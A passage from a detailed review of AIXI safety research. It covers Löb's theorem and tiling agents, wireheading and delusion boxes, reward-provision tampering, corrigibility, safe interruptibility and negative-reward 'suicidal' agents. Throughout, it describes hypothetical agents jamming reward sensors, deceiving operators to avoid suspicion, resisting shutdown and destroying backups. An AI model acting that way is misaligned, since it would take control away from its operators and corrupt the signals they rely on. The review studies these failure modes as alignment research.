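MIRI's researchers studied an idealized form of the problem, in which the agent takes an action only if it has proved in some formal theory $T$ that the action is safe. The agent wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It would like to conclude, without predicting any of the successor's actions, that they will all be safe, because the successor will act only on proofs in $T$ and whatever $T$ proves is true.

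Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks the claim that whatever $T$ proves is true. Let $\Box\varphi$ stand for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi .$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when $T$ can prove $\varphi$.

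The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Adding the assumption that $\varphi$ is false gives a larger theory, which proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. This amounts to proving the larger theory's own consistency, so by Gödel's result the larger theory is inconsistent. The assumption that $\varphi$ is false therefore contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

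Now let $\varphi$ be "action $a$ is safe". To establish that its successor's proof of $\varphi$ would be reliable, the agent must already be able to prove $\varphi$ itself. It would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, which building a smarter successor was meant to avoid. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can trust a successor that uses $T_2$, which can trust one that uses $T_1$, which can trust one that uses $T_0$, where the chain ends. Each generation also uses a weaker theory than the one before, even though the agent is trying to improve itself.

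In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for chains of successor agents that do not weaken with each generation. They called agents that approve successors much like themselves "tiling agents", because the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the Löbian obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved, and they had only a crude approach for agents that reason with probabilities.

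Letting an agent trust its own theory outright can also go wrong. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so it is safe to leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and no agent ever presses the button. The agents in Fallenstein and Soares's working paper could put off an important task forever in this way.

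The 2018 review describes a possible way forward, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. According to Everitt and colleagues, this theory avoids the Gödelian obstacles for agents that reason about improved versions of themselves. But it only covers what an agent should believe, so a designer would still have to work out how the agent should use those beliefs to choose a successor.

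### Why the 2016 theorem does not settle this

In the realistic value function, the term $V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}$ averages over everything the successor $\pi_{t+1}$ would do in every possible future. An agent that can calculate this term has already foreseen the successor's behaviour, so it does not need the kind of trust that Vingean reflection is about. Everitt and colleagues state their assumption that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

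The theorem also assumes that the initial policy is already optimal, so no successor can do better. It therefore does not cover the agents that would gain most from a smarter successor. Tětek and colleagues come closer to covering them, because their imperfect optimizers could in principle install something better, but they bound the size of the agent's error without asking how the agent could reason well enough to stay within that bound.

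Both lines of work apply to the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues use it as an example of an agent that modifies its policy. If the rewrite replaces the part that searches for proofs and acts on them, the machine has to justify relying on proofs it has not seen, so the Löbian obstacle applies.

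### Goals and successors in the textbook

In the draft opening chapter that Catt adapted, the dangerous agent keeps its bad goal for the reason Omohundro gave. Hutter says in the keynote transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* that a suitable reinforcement learning setup can stop agents from tampering with their own goals. This is close to the conclusion about realistic agents, although he gives no details in the keynote.

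The verdict for goal preservation is "unverified". The book probably covers it at least in part, likely in chapter 15, on AGI safety. The verdict should be "incorporated" if that chapter defines the three value functions or states the theorems, but no reader's account confirms that it does either.

Whether the book covers trust in successors is also unverified, but omission is more likely here. No available account of the book mentions Vingean reflection, Löb's theorem or tiling agents. The topic would also require a good deal of mathematical logic that the theory of AIXI doesn't otherwise need, so leaving it out of an introduction would be reasonable.

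## Wireheading

An agent that never changes its goal can still fail its designers by tampering with the reward they use to express that goal. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, who implanted electrodes in the pleasure centers of rats' brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts that the rats compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking natural rewards such as food.

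An agent can earn undeserved reward without tampering. Suppose designers want a robot to explore a building, and reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon discover that it can earn full reward by driving in circles. The reward signal correctly reports what the designers asked for, but they chose a bad reward function. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), a companion to the pair's paper on self-modification, uses this example to show how easily designers can make this mistake.

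If the designers instead reward the robot whenever its camera shows an unfamiliar room, it could tamper with its observations by holding photographs in front of the lens. It could also tamper with the reward signal by overwriting the part of its memory that stores the reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) likewise name wireheading, delusion boxes (devices for falsifying an agent's own inputs) and misspecified reward functions as separate reasons for criticizing reinforcement learning. The distinction matters because a better reward function would stop the robot from driving in circles, but no reward function can help if the robot overwrites the reward it computes.

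### Why AIXI would tamper with its reward

The argument that AIXI would tamper with its reward signal has five steps.

1. AIXI maximizes the rewards that arrive on its input channel. Nothing in its equation refers to what the designers meant by them.
2. In any real machine, those rewards come from something physical, such as a sensor, a cable or a person with a button, and some actions can interfere with it.
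3. A world in which this is possible is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn that it is in such a world.
4. Interfering brings more expected reward than doing the task, even after allowing for the effort and the risk of failure.
5. AIXI therefore interferes.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 holds even though AIXI is dualistic. The anvil problem arises because AIXI's hypotheses leave out the hardware that computes its choices. The source of its rewards, however, lies outside the agent, so AIXI can model it like any other part of the environment. Ending the dualism would therefore not remove the incentive to wirehead.

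The argument is weakest at steps 3 and 4. AIXI may never gather the evidence it needs, as in the two-button example. It may also expect its operators to catch it and cut off its reward. Both obstacles depend on the agent's circumstances, and a more capable agent would overcome them more easily.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model tampering with a hypothetical device they call the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's inputs. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the world in the usual way, and $d_t$ is a program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. If the world sends $o^e_t$, the agent receives

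$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider this likely. They then ask what four agents would do, all of which plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
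|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent, let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which allows for full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

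$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists. If it earns 0.9, the figure is about 91%. These figures are conservative because they are based on the assumption that an attempt earns nothing if there is no box. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough.

The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence that the box exists before it will use it, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it would take ten steps to reach the goal in the world but only three to fake the evidence, it will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

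The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for invented inputs, because they teach it nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be best suited to an AGI. They describe their results as statements with supporting arguments, not theorems, and the argument for this one assumes an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect similar behavior from an agent that has to learn the environment. Even if they are right, the agent seeks only to learn, so it has no reason to do anything people might want from it.

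### Goals about the world

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a utility function instead of a reward signal. Researchers connected with MIRI worked on this early. While a visiting fellow at MIRI's predecessor, Heinisch wrote *Universal agents and utility functions*, which replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function and considers whether the resulting agent would wirehead.

To avoid wireheading, an agent needs a utility function that depends on the state of the world, not just on its history of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function over such histories, and it fakes its observations. A chess agent with a utility function over world states would value positions in which it has actually won and would place no value on a sensor that falsely reported a win.

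Hibbard proposed that an agent should apply its utility function to its learned model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he compares this to his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that, if addicted, he would stop caring about his health and family, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

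This remedy requires the designers to write down what they want in terms the agent's model uses. Nobody knows how to do this for a goal like making people happy, and if the model is a neural network, the designers may not be able to tell which parts of it represent people. The utility function must also ignore the state of the agent's own sensors, because if it assigned high utility to a sensor stuck at 1, the agent would have a direct incentive to tamper with that sensor.

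### Value reinforcement learning

Designers like reward because they can supply it without defining their goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to keep this advantage while removing the agent's incentive to tamper with the reward.

In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$. Someone whose goals the agent should serve, such as a chess referee, observes the state and sends out an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The true utility function $u^*$ is unknown to the agent. The agent sees only

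$$r = d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ represents any tampering. If the sensor is intact, $r$ equals $\check r$. If it is stuck at 1, $r$ is always 1.

The agent uses $r$ as evidence about $u^*$. It has one set of beliefs, $B$, about what will happen and what its sensor will report. It has another, $C$, about which utility function is the true one. It values an action at

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

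Treating reward as evidence does not by itself stop the agent from tampering. After observing a reward of $r$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign the state a utility of $r$. The state's expected utility is then $r$, so the agent ranks its actions as an ordinary reward maximizer would.

Everitt and Hutter therefore add a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to,

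$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

In words, the agent must expect its sensor to report each reward exactly as often as it thinks that reward would be correct.

In one of their examples of the effect, a chess agent can move to a neutral position or to one that it thinks is probably lost. It considers two utility functions. Both give the neutral position 0, but $u_1$ gives the other position −1 and $u_2$ gives it 1. The agent correctly believes that $u_1$ is more likely, with a probability of 2/3. It can also jam its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1.

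| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 |
| Probably lost position, sensor intact | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Probably lost position, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

Without the constraint, the agent chooses to lose and jam the sensor. A reading of 1 in the probably lost position is possible only under $u_2$, so the agent would become certain that $u_2$ was right and that it had won. The constraint rules this out because the agent would be certain of getting a reading of 1 while thinking there is only a 1/3 chance that 1 is correct. The agent then compares the two remaining actions and moves to the neutral position.

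Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the constraint, the value of any permitted action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent's objective no longer includes the reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. A small simulation used 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the highest reward, 3. The constrained agent chose only from states that met the condition, and under most simulation settings these states all had an intact sensor.

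The theorem requires that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree wherever its sensor is intact and that at least one permitted action exists. Designers could make the beliefs agree by identifying a few states in which they know the sensor is intact. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had only ten possible utility functions. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors don't get corrupted unless the agent corrupts them deliberately. The constraint can't detect every fault. In the neutral position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the same reading as an intact one.

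The most serious limitation is that the agent acts only once, whereas AIXI acts indefinitely and what it learns from one reward affects its later choices. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to many steps as an open question and call their results only a tentative starting point.

### Choosing at random among good policies

In 2017, Everitt, Hutter and others studied agents whose reward channel may be corrupt, and proposed that such an agent choose at random among policies that seem good enough instead of taking the one that seems best.

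Suppose 100 policies appear to earn a reward of at least 0.9. Of these, 95 really earn 0.9, and the other five earn 0 and corrupt the sensor so that it reports 1. An agent that maximizes reported reward will pick one of the five and earn 0. An agent that picks at random from all 100 will earn 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, on average.

The method gives up some performance and assumes that corrupt policies are rare among those that look good. If 80 of the 100 were corrupt, the average would be only 0.18. The assumption is reasonable for occasional sensor faults, but less so for a highly capable agent that can find many ways to tamper.

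### Intervening in the provision of reward

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne extended the argument about AIXI to advanced agents in general in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. In their main example, a box displays a number that accurately measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

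The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward changes, the agent learns that it only needs to control what the camera sees, which gives it a reason to stop people from interfering.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent doubts that it will work. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step by honest work. During the test, it gets 1 if the camera hypothesis is right and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is right, it can also get 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1%. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the threshold is about 33%.

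The argument assumes that the agent can think of the camera hypothesis, has no strong initial bias against it and can test it without giving up much reward. It also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and that an agent able to outwit the people trying to stop it can seize control of the reward. The conclusion does not apply to an agent with a very short horizon, or to one that operators can reliably contain.

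A critic challenged the argument's relevance in a 2026 comment on the announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organization that studies variants of AIXI. The critic accepts that no reward schedule will get the intended behaviour from the kind of agents Cohen and colleagues describe, but finds this unsurprising because the mathematical problem those agents solve never required reward to communicate anything. The critic argues that developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and will change their methods if the signal stops working.

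The critic points out that developers currently train a model to predict large amounts of data, then apply reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes make performance easier to judge, and the earlier training may make it easier to predict how a model will generalize. The critic therefore expects developers to keep these features unless an alternative also lets them communicate what they want.

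This objection is strong against the claim that today's training methods must produce something like AIXI. AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. Even if the objection is right, AIXI itself could still be unsafe, and developers might not always notice in time that the signal has stopped working.

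The critic would prefer to model the problem as an assistance game, in which an agent helps a person whose goals it must infer from that person's behaviour. Inferring goals doesn't automatically prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained agent treats reward as evidence of someone's goals, but still jams the sensor because it takes the jammed reading at face value. An agent with a correct model of how its sensors can mislead it would have no reason to jam them. Everitt and Hutter think such a model would probably solve the problem directly, but fear it is too hard to specify. The critic is more optimistic, because people know that their senses can mislead them and still learn what others want.

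### What a wireheaded agent would do next

In his keynote on superintelligence, Hutter discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward, and compared it to drug use. According to one viewer's summary of the recording, he also conjectured that a wireheaded agent would still try to preserve itself and would acquire power and resources to do so, and he invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. If the conjecture is true, such an agent might not be harmless, even though it already has everything it wants. The posted transcript is rough and omits the conjecture, so his exact wording is uncertain.

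Discounting gives some support to the part about self-preservation. Suppose a wireheaded agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until its operators disconnect it, with a 1% chance of disconnection after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected discounted total is about 50, and eliminating the risk would raise this to 100. With $\gamma = 0.5$, eliminating the risk would raise the total only from 1.98 to 2, so the agent has almost no reason to do it.

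Ring and Orseau reached a related result in 2011 for an agent that has a delusion box but whose code the environment can overwrite with a program that earns no reward. If the agent knows its environment, its best policy is the same as if its only goal were to keep its code intact. Unlike a human drug user, the agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because it needs to falsify only the reward.

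*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further, arguing that the best policy for a tampering agent includes preventing people from switching it off. It also argues that even the prospect of tampering later gives an agent a reason to deceive people now. Such an agent might behave well only to avoid suspicion.

The viewer who summarized Hutter's talk suggested, more hopefully, that the agent might alter itself until it needs almost no resources to stay satisfied. But AIXI's equation counts future rewards, and an agent that values them has a reason to secure them. It is harder to say whether it would seek power to do so. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a delusion box might protect itself by hiding or negotiating as well as by eliminating threats. Nobody has shown in general which of these would be best for a wireheaded agent, so Hutter's claim about power remains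 a conjecture.

### Value learning and ontology identification

MIRI's researchers see wireheading as part of the larger problem of value specification. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a version of their research agenda, has a section on this larger problem. Even an agent that never tampered with its reward signal would have to learn what its designers value, which MIRI calls the value-learning problem.

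A related difficulty is ontology identification, which means finding which parts of an agent's model of the world correspond to the things its goal refers to. In MIRI's standard example, programmers want an AI system to make diamond, and define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. The system then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but does not include carbon atoms as basic objects. It has to work out which arrangements of particles count as diamond.

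A reward signal avoids this difficulty, because a reward of 1 is the same number whatever physical theory the agent believes. But this also makes AIXI open to wireheading, because it values the number rather than the diamond. If designers instead give the agent a goal about diamonds, it has no reason to falsify the number, but the designers must then solve ontology identification. This is especially hard for AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that need not describe the world using any common set of objects.

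Value reinforcement learning does not solve the problem either. Everitt and Hutter define every utility function over a fixed set of states, so they assume the agent's description of the world stays the same while it learns what to value. They name two open problems for their agent: ontology identification and "unforeseen inductions", where an agent generalizes from its evidence in a way its designers did not expect.

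### Wireheading in the textbook

The book's coverage of wireheading is unverified, though chapter 15, on AGI safety, probably discusses it. The subject has interested Hutter for a long time. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits him with discussing the possibility of agents corrupting the source of their rewards, and Hutter also raised it in his keynote. But Wyeth's account of the book does not mention wireheading, and the only related keyword Hutter and colleagues list for the book is "AGI-safety".

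The verdict should be "incorporated" if the chapter gives the delusion box or value reinforcement learning with their formulas. Whether it presents any remedy as a solution is also unverified. Calling a remedy a solution would claim more than Everitt and Hutter did in 2016, when they proved their result for only a single action.

The value-learning problem and ontology identification are also "unverified". Value learning is more likely to appear in the book because Hutter helped develop a formal version of it. Ontology identification fits less easily into an introduction to AIXI, whose goal is to maximize a number it receives on an input channel.

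## Death, shutdown and correction

An agent needs some way to represent its own end in order to weigh the reward it would lose by being switched off, whether or not it has wireheaded. This looks difficult for a dualistic agent, because its hypotheses leave out the hardware that computes its choices. But the missing probability in a semimeasure, which has always been part of AIXI's mathematics, could represent the agent's end.

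### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In an environment $\nu$, the chance of death after action $a_t$ is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

For example, if an agent would see a light with probability 0.6 and darkness with probability 0.3, and no other percept is possible, its chance of death is 0.1. Death here means that no percept arrives. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives none never acts again.

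An alternative model of death replaces the missing probability with a death percept, which arrives with probability $L_\nu$ and then repeats forever with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in both models. The value formula weights each reward by the probability of receiving it, so missing probability and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the total.

This means AIXI can take death into account even if its designers never give it a concept of death. It also means AIXI values death at exactly 0, although nobody chose that number.

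### Why the reward range matters

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step if it lives, and can also take an action that will certainly kill it. Living has value 0.5 and dying has value 0, so the agent chooses to live. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living has value −0.5 but dying still has value 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

| Change to the rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
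|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | Live |
| Subtract 1 from every reward | −0.5 | 0 | Die |
| Subtract 1 and give death an explicit reward of −1 | −0.5 | −1 | Live |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how the options rank, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so every option loses the same amount. The last row of the table shows how designers could restore this property.

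Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the agent would prefer to live only while it expected its total reward to be above zero.

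### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and surviving leads it to underestimate the danger. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step, and AIXI initially assigns this environment a probability of 90%. It assigns the other 10% to a safe version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. AIXI's initial estimate of the risk is therefore 9% per step.

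Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to its twin, by 0.9. After 21 steps, the two are about equally likely and the estimated risk is 5%. After 50 steps, the estimate is about 0.4%, although the true risk is still 10%. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from that.

Martin and colleagues prove that no history can raise the weight AIXI gives to a computable environment that might kill it, relative to an otherwise identical environment without that risk. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk is.

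AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, the environment where the cliff is deadly and the otherwise identical one where it is safe have made the same predictions so far, so their relative weights have not changed. A cautious agent therefore stays cautious. Taking risks and surviving makes an agent bolder, so near misses in the anvil problem would make AIXI less careful.

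### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability has much to do with death. AIXI's hypotheses include semimeasures because no algorithm can separate the programs that keep making predictions from those that stop. Missing probability may therefore show only that a hypothesis stops making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

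Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. In the example with the light, the missing 0.1 could belong to the light, to darkness or partly to each, so the probability of the light is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent needs a rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities. They study the Choquet integral, which in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the rule gives AIXI's usual values.

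The two interpretations come apart in an environment where every reward is at least 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history instead. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes the safe action has a value of 1. If missing probability means death, an agent that always takes the risky action has a value of

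$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\tfrac{2}{3},$$

so it should play safe. If missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking the risky action is then worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,(1+2^{-t})=\tfrac{4}{3},$$

so the agent should take the risk.

Under this rule, the reward range also no longer matters. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst continuation from 0 to −1 per step, so the agent that expected 0.5 now compares −0.5 with −1 and still prefers to live.

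The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage, because it lets a program approximate the value from below for a broad class of utility functions. This is not generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest researchers might instead look for a well-justified way to normalize the probabilities, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

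### An agent that prefers to stop

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that designers could make every reward negative as a safety mechanism, and Hutter repeated the idea in his 2024 keynote. While the agent is too weak to end its own existence, it does best by performing its task well and keeping its losses small. Once it becomes capable enough, it prefers to stop functioning.

Other tripwire proposals require designers to specify a condition the agent must not violate, which a very capable agent might get around. Here, stopping serves the agent's own objective, so there is no condition to enforce.

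The timing of the shutdown is harder to control. Suppose good work gets a reward of −0.2 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that working forever is worth −2. If the operators respond to a failed attempt to stop by giving a reward of −1 at every later step, failure is worth −10. The agent will then make the attempt once it puts its chance of success above 80%. If failure carries no penalty, any chance is enough. In both cases, the timing depends on the agent's ability to shut itself down, which may have little to do with its ability to harm people. A weak agent that can reach its own plug would stop too early, and one with well-protected hardware might become dangerous before it could stop itself.

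The agent might also give up. Suppose it starts out thinking that a method either works half the time or never works, and that both are equally likely. After five failures, the probability that the method ever works falls to 1/33.

A respondent to the forum question *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?*, who had read the slides but not watched the whole talk, raised two broader objections. One is that if a developer's system stops when it becomes very capable, another developer can build one that doesn't. The respondent also doubted that systems with explicit reward ranges could compete with the best commercial models. Any safety measure that reduces performance faces some version of the objection about competitiveness, but it is particularly strong here because the system would shut down just as it became most useful.

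The other objection is that the agent might do harm before it stops. People built it for tasks that require it to keep running, so it may need to overpower them to stop them from forcing it to continue. Being switched off is not death if the operators can restart the machine, because from the agent's point of view the history would resume, along with the negative rewards. The agent would therefore have a reason to destroy its backups and disable anyone able to restore it. Martin and colleagues accept that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

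### Corrigibility

MIRI's researchers wanted agents that accept being switched off but don't try to bring it about. In 2015, they introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They studied a simple case in which the agent has a shutdown button and should meet four conditions.

- It shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
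- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not try to get anyone to press the button.
- It preserves this behaviour when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

Changing the reward range cannot meet these conditions. If shutdown is permanent, an agent with positive rewards has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and one with negative rewards has a reason to get someone to press it. An agent would be indifferent only if its expected future reward were exactly zero, and that expectation changes as it learns.

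Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a more direct approach: combining two utility functions, with a switch that changes the agent's goal from one to the other. An agent that expects a utility of 0.8 from normal operation and 0.1 from shutting down will try to prevent the shutdown. If the designers raise the utility of shutting down to 1, the agent will try to cause it. They could instead add a correction of 0.7 to the original 0.1, so that both outcomes are worth 0.8 and the agent has no reason to influence the switch.

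But an agent that is equally satisfied with both outcomes gains nothing from a working button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one or to build one into its successors. In 2015, MIRI's researchers reported that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the conditions, and they described the problem as wide open.

Holtman later constructed a safety layer that counteracts an advanced agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals (*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, 2019). He proves that the layer works in a detailed model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions. His proof is a formal answer to the claim that such incentives are unavoidable, but designers of a real system would still have to show that the model fits their system.

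### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem, in which an operator sometimes takes over an agent's actions for a while. They wanted the agent to learn its task without learning to avoid or seek these interruptions.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per day for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of all days, and if the robot is working outdoors when it rains, the operator takes over and drives it inside, so it gets no reward that day. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5 per day, and a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors. A safely interruptible robot learns what the reward for outdoor work would be without interruptions, so it keeps going outside.

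Some common learning algorithms are already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next, even if an operator chose something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the action actually taken, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change makes it safely interruptible too. They also proved that an idealized, uncomputable agent can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

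AIXI assumes that its own policy will choose every future action, so it does not plan around an operator who will override its choices. This makes it easier to interrupt. Wyeth's redefined AIXI, which learns from harmless damage, loses this advantage. It can learn that an operator's interventions reduce its reward, and so may try to avoid them. A remedy for the anvil problem may therefore make an agent harder to interrupt.

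Safe interruptibility is weaker than corrigibility. It keeps the agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but gives the agent no reason to help its operators, protect the button or build the same behaviour into a successor.

### Mentors and short episodes

Michael Cohen and Hutter have also studied agents that have less reason to take risks or seek power. A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts, and defers to a human mentor when all its own options look too risky. If the hypotheses predict values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for an action, the agent values it at 0.1 and defers to a mentor whom it expects to earn 0.5. In another design, the agent maximizes only the reward within the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door of a sealed room, so the agent has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside. These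 designs depend on a competent mentor and a room that really is sealed, respectively. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests that developers could try to approximate both features in trained systems by using only short-term feedback and detecting unfamiliar situations.

### Death and correction in the textbook

The book covers at least some of the mathematics needed to represent the end of an agent. Wyeth and Hutter cite section 2.8.2, in the background chapter, for conjectures and suggestions about semimeasures. They followed that section's paragraph on "Including Finite Sequences" when assigning probabilities to histories that stop. Whether the book interprets the probability missing from a semimeasure as death is unverified.

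It is also unverified which of these proposals appear in chapter 15, on AGI safety. The reward range is a likely candidate, because Hutter co-wrote the 2016 paper and chose the idea for his keynote. He also discussed pessimistic and episodic agents there. Hutter and colleagues mention the potential consequences of superintelligent agents in the book's abstract, but not shutdown, corrigibility or interruptibility.

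MIRI's criticism about error tolerance is that an agent with a flawed goal will resist correction. The verdict on whether the book incorporates this criticism is "unverified". The draft opening chapter describes an agent that disables whatever might stop it. If the printed book keeps that passage, it incorporates the criticism at least partly. The verdict should change to "incorporated" if chapter 15 states the conditions for corrigibility or the results on safe interruptibility, but no available reader's account mentions either.

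## The choice of prior, limited computation and decision theory

An AIXI agent that has always avoided a cliff never learns whether the fall would have killed it, so it keeps whatever beliefs about the cliff its prior gave it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how harmful this can be. For almost any policy, however foolish, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI keep following it. This criticism comes from within the tradition, since Hutter created AIXI and Jan Leike was his doctoral student.

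### The dogmatic prior

AIXI weights environments by the length of their shortest programs, which depends on the choice of universal computer (roughly, the programming language). This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching computers changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits and so changes the predictor's total error by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

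Their main construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left". They define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. They then mix this environment with the ordinary mixture:

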